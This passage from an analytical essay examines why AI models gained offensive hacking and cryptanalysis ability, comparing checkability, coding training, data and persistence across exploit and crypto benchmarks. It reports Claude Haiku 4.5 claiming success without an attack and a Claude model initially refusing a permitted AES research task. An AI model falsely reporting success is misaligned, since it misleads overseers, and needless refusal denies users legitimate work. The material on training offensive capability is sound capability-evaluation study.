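Developers can also train models on successful attempts. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a target, has a model attack the copy many times, and trains the model on the attempts that pass the check. CTF-Dojo used its 486 successful attempts in much the same way. The check picks out the successes, as in generate-and-check, but the model also retains some of what it learned when it attacks new targets.

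Each round of training reduces the number of attempts needed in the next. At a success rate of 8%, a developer needs 12.5 attempts on average for each accepted example. If training on those examples raised the rate to 24%, the next round would need about four. A model with a success rate of zero would produce no examples to train on.

The check can improve a scaffold in a similar way. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one of their scaffolds and kept a new version only if it scored higher on practice tasks from Cybench. The improvement lasted, although the model inside the scaffold was not trained further.

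A newer model's score on a fixed budget can't show whether the model learned from thousands of exploits that passed a check or from writing ordinary software.

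## How much came from general training on code

Outsiders don't know how much security work went into training the models that hack best. The models' skill could be a side effect of learning to program or come from training on hacking itself. Verifier's law applies differently in the two cases, because the models would have learned from different checks.

### By-product or direct training

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, an explanation repeated in 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Claw Times. This doesn't rule out security tasks in training, since a company can include them without aiming for the ability to write browser exploits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger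 claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks.

After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI also raised the possibility that hacking skill is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* presents this as AISI's view of a broader trend. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports more cautiously that if hacking skill is such a by-product, further gains could follow quickly.

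GPT-5.5 is a weak example of hacking ability as a by-product of general training on code, though, because it may well have been trained to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described that earlier model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Mythos Preview was also trained specifically on hacking, but has no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative. Beren argues that hacking suits reinforcement learning well because there is plenty of free software to attack and success is easy to judge. Beren adds that Anthropic had already built the sandboxes for training on code, and could have turned its own safety tests into training tasks. The argument also draws on the model's gains, which were huge in hacking, substantial in coding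 and smaller in most other areas.

Some developers openly train on security, as Xiaomi did with its MiMo models. The open question is how much such training adds.

If hacking ability is a by-product of general training on code, hacking scores should rise with coding scores, and at several companies at about the same time. They should lag on attacks that have little in common with programming. If direct training in hacking matters more, models that had it should score higher on hacking than their general ability predicts.

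### Gains from training on security tasks

Published experiments show that training directly on hacking tasks improves hacking ability, at least for small models. It more than doubled how often Normann and colleagues' model gained administrator rights, and CTF-Dojo's training produced a smaller gain on CTF tasks. The companies' own comparisons involve much stronger models but are less controlled.

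GPT-5.3-Codex solved 77.6% of OpenAI's CTF tasks, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Whether this exceeds what general ability would predict depends on the coding test used for comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF tasks | 67.4% | 77.6% | 10.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.4 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 5.4 |
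| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 13.3 |

Terminal-Bench is probably a fairer comparison for the CTF gain than SWE-Bench Pro, because CTF tasks also involve a lot of command-line work. The comparison with Terminal-Bench suggests that the CTF gain was mostly part of a general improvement and that security training added little, whereas the comparison with SWE-Bench Pro suggests that the gain came from security training.

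OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security professionals. The specialised version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, and 69.8% compared with 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding and proving flaws in complex software. Its lead was much larger on ExploitGym, where it solved about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.5.

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI also made GPT-5.5-Cyber more willing to help with hacking. If the ordinary model refused some tasks, those refusals would count as failures and exaggerate the specialised model's advantage in skill. OpenAI says the new version is more capable as well as more permissive, but doesn't describe its training.

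### Two models without security training

Anthropic has made a firmer statement about two later models than about Mythos Preview. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on hacking tasks. If that is accurate, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows how much hacking skill can come from general training.

The improvement was large. The table uses results that Anthropic published in July 2026. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

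| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets where the model at least caused a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets where the model took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

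The OSS-Fuzz rows come from an internal Anthropic test with about 830 entry points to open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw with no hint about where it is, then get as far as it can towards an exploit.

These results weaken Beren's argument, which relies on the rule of thumb that a huge jump in one skill usually comes from targeted training. Full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 between two models that, according to Anthropic, had no such training. As with Mythos Preview, fairly steady progress could look like a leap because an exploit takes many steps.

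General training on code helped models find flaws much more than it helped them exploit those flaws. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at causing memory errors but took full control of fewer than a third as many programs. This fits the account of hacking ability as a by-product of general training, since programmers look for mistakes in code every day but rarely try to exploit corrupted memory.

The remaining gap in building exploits is large and harder to explain by coding ability, because Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at several demanding programming tasks. Opus 5 made one piece of code run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5, and the compiler it wrote passed 80.9% of the complex tests, compared with 85.3%. On CursorBench, a coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards.

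Direct training could account for that difference, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether Mythos 5 had any. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi thinks the lack of security training explains part of the gap and suspects that model size is also key, because larger models have their biggest advantage on the most complex tasks. Beren takes nearly the opposite view of size and expects existing open models to reach about the same level with the right training tasks.

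The gap also disappears on some tests. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks from inside. Opus 5 finished one test range, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer range with antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model had, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so attackers have less need to write difficult exploits. If Mythos 5 did have security training, it seems to have helped mostly with building exploits.

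Opus 5's hacking skill may not have come entirely from general training either. Anthropic trained it partly on material that other models had generated. If one of those models had been trained on hacking tasks, some of its skill could have passed to Opus 5 through that material.

### Coding and hacking scores at other companies

OpenAI's models went from solving 27% of CTF tasks in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 76% in November, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Both models came before OpenAI's first model trained directly to find vulnerabilities. In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described three jumps in hacking ability, each with a new coding model, and attributed such jumps to general progress.

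This supports the by-product account, with two reservations. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns training to identify vulnerabilities, so earlier models may still have practised on CTF puzzles. The 49-point rise also can't be compared with GPT-5.3-Codex's 10-point gain, because OpenAI must have changed the tasks or the scoring. It called GPT-5.2-Codex a further jump over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but two months later reported a score of only 67.4% for it.

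Coding and hacking ability don't always rise together, because a developer can limit one without limiting the other. According to ITPro, Anthropic said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking ability while training Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported a big leap in the model's coding, while thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.8 inherited some of that suppression, part of Opus 5's improvement would come from regaining lost ability, and the table above would overstate what general training added.

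Plotting hacking scores against general ability for models from several companies could show whether hacking skill came from general training on code or direct security training. A model with direct security training should score higher than its general ability predicts. Epoch AI's hacking index plots scores against release dates instead, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead could reflect security training or unusually high general ability for its release date.

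Epoch AI also collected CyScenarioBench scores that are comparable across companies. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the attacks and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Under the by-product account, good coding models from any company should be able to hack. The two zeros seem to count against that account, though the test is hard and gives no credit for nearly completing an attack, and Gemini 3 Pro is an older model.

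The timing of progress is weak evidence about whether hacking ability came from general training on code or from security training. GPT-5.5 came close behind Mythos Preview, as expected if both companies were getting better at training models to code, but also if they were copying each other's security training. The similar doubling times for hacking and software also fit both explanations.

### How far open models trail

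If hacking ability is a by-product of general training on code, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should trail closed models by about as much in hacking as in everything else, but if it depends on private collections of security tasks, the gap in hacking should be larger.

AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with older Claude models implies a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks and seven on simulated networks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models, which include the best open ones, are seven months behind American models overall. The lag in hacking is therefore no greater than the overall lag, which favours the by-product account. The comparison is rough because the hacking figures describe a single model, while the overall figure describes Chinese models as a group.

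Exploit building may again be the exception. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, released three months earlier, succeeded on 21, according to Cheng and colleagues, who combined its runs with and without reminders to keep going. A lack of security training could explain Kimi K3's result, but so could weaker general ability, since Opus 4.8 also managed almost nothing on that test.

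Beren predicted in April 2026 that open models would probably match Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a year. If they do, that won't show that security training was the cause, because their coding will have improved too. An open model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but remained well behind it at coding would be better evidence.

### When the relevant check is a unit test

A unit test automatically runs one small part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. A model that practises against such tests has to learn how data moves through a program and what happens when an input is unusual. Finding security flaws requires the same knowledge.

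If hacking skill is mainly a by-product of general training on code, models learned it more from unit tests than from crashes and flags. Verifier's law could then be right about code but apply to hacking only indirectly, since the rapid progress in hacking would have come from how easily code can be checked.

This changes prediction 2, about the order of the stages. AI would first master the stages that most resemble programming, whether or not they have the best checks. Opus 5's results fit this version better than the original. Finding memory flaws and building exploits have similarly good checks, but general training brought Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 only at finding flaws.

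Prediction 4, that a better check brings faster gains, would also need a different test, because a better crash detector can't speed up training that never uses it. Crashes and flags would still help the model during an attack, regardless of how it learned to write exploits.

The two accounts can also both be true. Beren suggests that programming skills let models succeed at hacking often enough for reinforcement learning to start working. General training would then supply the early successes that the law seems to require, and reinforcement learning would build on them by rewarding crashes or captured flags.

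### The missing ablation

If the two kinds of training do build on each other, their contributions can't be added up. Suppose a model exploits 1% of a set of flaws after security training alone, 10% after coding training alone and 50% after both. Leaving out the security training lowers the rate by 40 points, and leaving out the coding training lowers it by 49. Those drops add up to 89 points, but the rate with both kinds of training is only 50%.

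Researchers could measure how much general training on code contributed with an ablation, which repeats a training run with one ingredient removed. They would train four copies of the same model: one on code, one on security tasks, one on both and one on neither. Each copy should get the same amount of training, with unrelated tasks such as mathematics replacing whatever was left out. Researchers would then test the copies on new hacking tasks, scoring the discovery of vulnerabilities separately from their exploitation.

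Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is the nearest public substitute for the experiment, but the two models may differ in size and data as well as in security training. To do the experiment properly, an outsider would need the model from before its security training, the company's private collection of tasks, and enough computing power for several large training runs. Testers such as AISI usually get only a finished model or a late version of one.

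Researchers can run the experiment on a small open model, but the result may not hold for a large one. Opus 4.7 did not need the security training that Normann and colleagues' small model needed, even though Anthropic had tried to limit Opus 4.7's hacking ability.

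## Explanations other than checkability

Several factors other than checkability could each explain part of AI's gain in hacking ability since 2024. People have published a great deal about hacking, AI companies have put money into it, and it takes place almost entirely on computers. Models have also improved at long tasks of every kind, and much of the world's software has never had a careful audit. Separating these explanations from checkability requires cases where we would expect different results depending on which is right.

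### Published code and write-ups

Models learn from text, and there is a lot of public text to learn hacking from, including open-source code, databases of known flaws and their fixes, and write-ups by people who solved CTF tasks. If this text drives progress, models should do best at whatever people have written about most, even when tasks are checked in the same way. The CTF results are weak evidence for this, since models were unexpectedly good at exploiting browsers, which is a well-documented skill.

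Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption and similar schemes, allows a larger test. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 schemes to attack, mostly entries in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. Every attack was checked the same way, by requiring the program the model submitted to defeat the scheme again with fresh random secrets. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack, but only 4% to 9% of the others at full strength.

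If models depend on published text, we would expect this gap, but many of the unbroken schemes may have no practical attack at all. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a better test because its best attack was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. None of the six models reproduced that attack. Four recovered the secret with simpler mathematics, using at least twice as much data as the published method needs at its best, and two of them used a trick that isn't in the paper. This result fits the idea that models rely on text for the most advanced techniques, although the published method may simply be hard to invent.

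Fluri and colleagues also gave three models documents describing the published attacks on the 49 schemes. Opus 4.8 went from 36 successes to 45, mainly because it learned from the documents which weakness to target. Sonnet 5 rose only from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44, because they more often failed to turn a known attack into a working program. In nearly half of the successes, the model never opened the document. The models had already read about cryptography in training, so the test can't show how they would do without having read about it at all.

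Some tasks have a strict check but few examples to learn from. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that a computer can prove correct against a specification. Scores rose quickly at first, partly because some specifications were weak or gave away useful code. After the researchers removed tasks with those flaws, the model's reward at the end of training was only 9.7% on tasks it hadn't practised.

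*T1* (2026) reports a similar problem with command-line tasks. Complete successes were too rare for the model to learn from, so the researchers rewarded it for each requirement it met. The text a model has read may matter most at this point in training, because enough examples make some early successes more likely.

Programmers have argued in print for decades about how to write clean, simple code, but there is no good check for it. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, complains that models write bloated, brittle code and says he couldn't get one to simplify a small project of his. He suspects that training doesn't adequately reward style. This is one programmer's experience, but it suggests that plenty of text about a skill can't make up for a missing check.

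### Money and attention

In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called verifiability the "most predictive feature" to look at. But by April 2026, he was attributing models' uneven abilities both to whether a task is verifiable and to whether "labs care" about it.

Karpathy's example is chess. Models improved greatly at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he credits a decision at OpenAI to add a large amount of chess data to the training. Chess was just as easy to check before that decision, so checkability can't explain the timing. But the example is as much about data as about attention, and Karpathy was recalling it in an interview and gave no measurements.

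Karpathy also had an AI model summarise the interview, and the summary that he posted contains a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the factors multiply, a checkable task that no company trains on should show no spike. The formula has no units, and its factors overlap, since companies pay attention to tasks that make money. It is useful as a list of possible causes, but not for calculating how much each one contributed.

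If investment matters most, AI should be slower to master checkable tasks with little commercial value. Counting the letters in "strawberry" is easy to check, but few customers would pay for it, and models got it wrong until developers fixed the problem. This is weak evidence for the investment explanation, though, because models process words in chunks of several letters, which also makes the letters harder to count.

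Cryptanalysis counts against a narrow version of this explanation. Breaking old competition entries earns an AI company very little, yet models improved at it quickly. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, broke 9 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, while Mythos 5, from June 2026, broke 42. Opus 5 also made a large jump in hacking, although Anthropic says it avoided training the model on hacking tasks. So a company doesn't have to target a skill to improve it. Investment could still be the cause indirectly, because companies spend heavily on training for code and mathematics, and those skills may carry over to cryptanalysis and hacking.

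### Work done in text and terminals

Hacking suits language models well because it is done by typing commands and reading the output. It doesn't require building a robot or waiting for a chemical reaction. If this is the main reason for the progress, models should improve just as fast at other text-based computer work, whether or not anyone can check the results.

Verifier's law already includes part of this explanation. Jason Wei writes that speed of iteration is critical and that faster iteration made progress in the digital world much faster than in the physical one. But the only one of his five properties that concerns speed is how quickly an answer can be checked, and an attempt can take far longer than the check. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted over 15 hours, while comparing the password hash at the end takes an instant.

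How a model operates a computer also seems to matter, separately from how its work is checked. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rated whether software can do each work task through commands, without clicking on a screen. This rating was only weakly related to their other seven, which include how the task is checked. In METR's time horizon measurements, agents that had to use a mouse lagged far behind those working on software, which suggests that the difference affects results.

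A convenient setting isn't enough for AI to do well, however. The AI tests that METR asked models to design required only text and code, but none was useful. Avoiding detection on a network also happens largely at the command line, yet GPT-6 Astra did no better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tasks lack a good check, so these results favour checkability over the setting as the explanation.

### Longer work and recovery from errors

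In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He attributed the change to better quality, "long-term coherence and tenacity". If this general improvement explains the gains in hacking, models should have improved at other long tasks at about the same time, and the longest attacks should have benefited most. The timing fits, since models also became much better at building exploits in spring 2026.

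CryptanalysisBench supports this explanation too. In most failures on schemes with known attacks, the model had found the right weakness but ran out of time before it had a working program. When Fluri and colleagues raised Mythos 5's time limit from two hours per task to sixteen, its successes on these schemes rose from 42 to 47. Among the schemes without a known practical attack, including weakened versions, 57 tasks went from failure to success and 12 from success to failure. On about 49 of the 57, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run.

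More time helps only a model that can use it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, broke none of the 49 schemes. It often stopped early and either submitted a key of all zeros or claimed success without an attack.

An AI can recover from an error only if it detects the error, so better persistence should help most on tasks with good checks. This makes the effect of persistence hard to distinguish from the effect of checkability. A fair comparison would need long tasks that give little feedback, and few such tasks have scores.

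### Targets that few people had examined

Some of the success may be due to weak software. If nobody has audited a program carefully, almost anyone who looks will find flaws. If so, AI should find many flaws in neglected code and few in heavily examined code, and it should find fewer over time as people fix the easy ones.

The breaks in CryptanalysisBench fit this explanation well. Models broke 14 schemes in the benchmark's main tier of full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. They broke ten through bugs in the sample code that came with the scheme, two through gaps in the written specification, and only two through a flaw in the design itself.

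One of these two was SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found the same way to recover its whole key with two requests. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of the flaw. Such a simple flaw probably went unnoticed because few people had looked for it.

Weak targets can explain why models find so many flaws, but not why newer models scored higher on the same targets in ExploitBench. Target weakness also only partly explains the results on curl, because AI tools kept finding vulnerabilities in it despite years of close examination.

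### HAWK and a weakened AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists it among the schemes the agency kept after 18 months of evaluation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack on it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

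HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. An attacker has to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos Preview did.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would require doubling the key length, and the designers withdrew the scheme.

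Anyone can check the attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. The result therefore fits verifier's law, although Anthropic doesn't report whether it trained the model on similar problems. The work was more mathematics than programming, so practice at writing software can't easily explain all of it. But developers also train models on mathematics with checkable answers, which may have helped.

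The text explanation is also strong here. Mythos Preview began with an extensive review of published research, which had brought people most of the way to the attack but did not include the last step. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the cryptographer Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK, says that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and says that a human reached similar results later that week.

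HAWK was only partly a weak target. Experts had reviewed it for two years, but it was a young design that its creators had pushed towards maximum efficiency. Persistence clearly helped, since one copy of the model rejected the key idea too early and the other then found a way to make it work.

In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type, but nobody can run it because it still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

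The AES result counts against the idea that models succeed only where the final check is quick, because the two discoveries cost about the same. The model could still test parts of its reasoning by computer along the way, though. The result also counts against weak targets as an explanation, since few ciphers have had more scrutiny than AES. Published text even hindered the model at first. Claude refused to look for an improvement because AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and a researcher had to keep pushing it to try. Anthropic chose which results to publish, so the two cases can't show how often the model fails at either kind of problem.

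### How the causes feed one another

Checkable tasks attract benchmarks because they are easy to score. Companies compete on these benchmarks, and the competition attracts money and training data. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that the tasks models can judge accurately tend to be the ones they can solve, so checkability is hard to separate from difficulty. In a simple comparison of checkable and uncheckable work, all of these effects would look like effects of checkability.

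Some rivals may be steps by which checkability works. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model in which AI's productivity at a task depends on data:

productivity = f × D^η

Here D is the amount of useful data, η is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each extra piece of data worth less, and f varies from task to task. If η is 0.5, doubling f has the same effect as quadrupling the data. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that easily checked tasks may have a higher f because they produce useful data faster. If so, checkability and data are parts of one explanation. The link between checkability and f is an assumption of the model, and they don't test it.

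If checkability helps AI partly by increasing the amount of data available for a task, comparing only tasks with equal amounts of data would hide much of its effect. Similarly, a study of whether exercise prevents heart disease would understate the benefit if it compared only people with the same blood pressure, because exercise helps partly by lowering blood pressure.

The setting helps make hacking checkable, because work done on a computer is easier to check automatically. Investment has several causes, and companies would pay for better coding models even if code were harder to check. People wrote much of the public material on hacking for each other, long before anyone trained a language model on it. Of the five explanations, weak targets depend least on checkability, since neglected software exists whether or not a program can confirm its flaws.

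The most useful cases are therefore those where only one factor changes, such as when a model is given a published attack or more hours. The ratings by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest another test. Power plant operators and railroad conductors do work that involves little text but has checkable outcomes that a computer can simulate. The work of musicians and chief executives involves more text, but its outcomes are harder to check and simulate. If AI learns the operators' and conductors' non-physical tasks first, that would be evidence against text as the main cause, though ease of simulation could still explain the result.

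In the table, "fits" means an explanation predicts the result, "against" means it predicts a different result, and a dash means the case doesn't really test the explanation.

| Case | Checkability | Published text | Investment | Text and terminals | Longer work | Weak targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Fits | Partly | – | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Faster attack on weakened AES | Against | Partly | – | Fits | Fits | Against |
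| AIMer: best attack missed, simpler ones found | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Programs with proofs: low scores despite a strict check | Against | Fits | – | Against | – | – |
| Clean code: poor results despite plenty of text | Fits | Against | Fits | Against | – | – |
| Chess: jump after OpenAI added data | Against | Fits | Fits | – | – | – |
| Opus 5: jump without training on hacking tasks | Partly | – | Against | – | Fits | Against |
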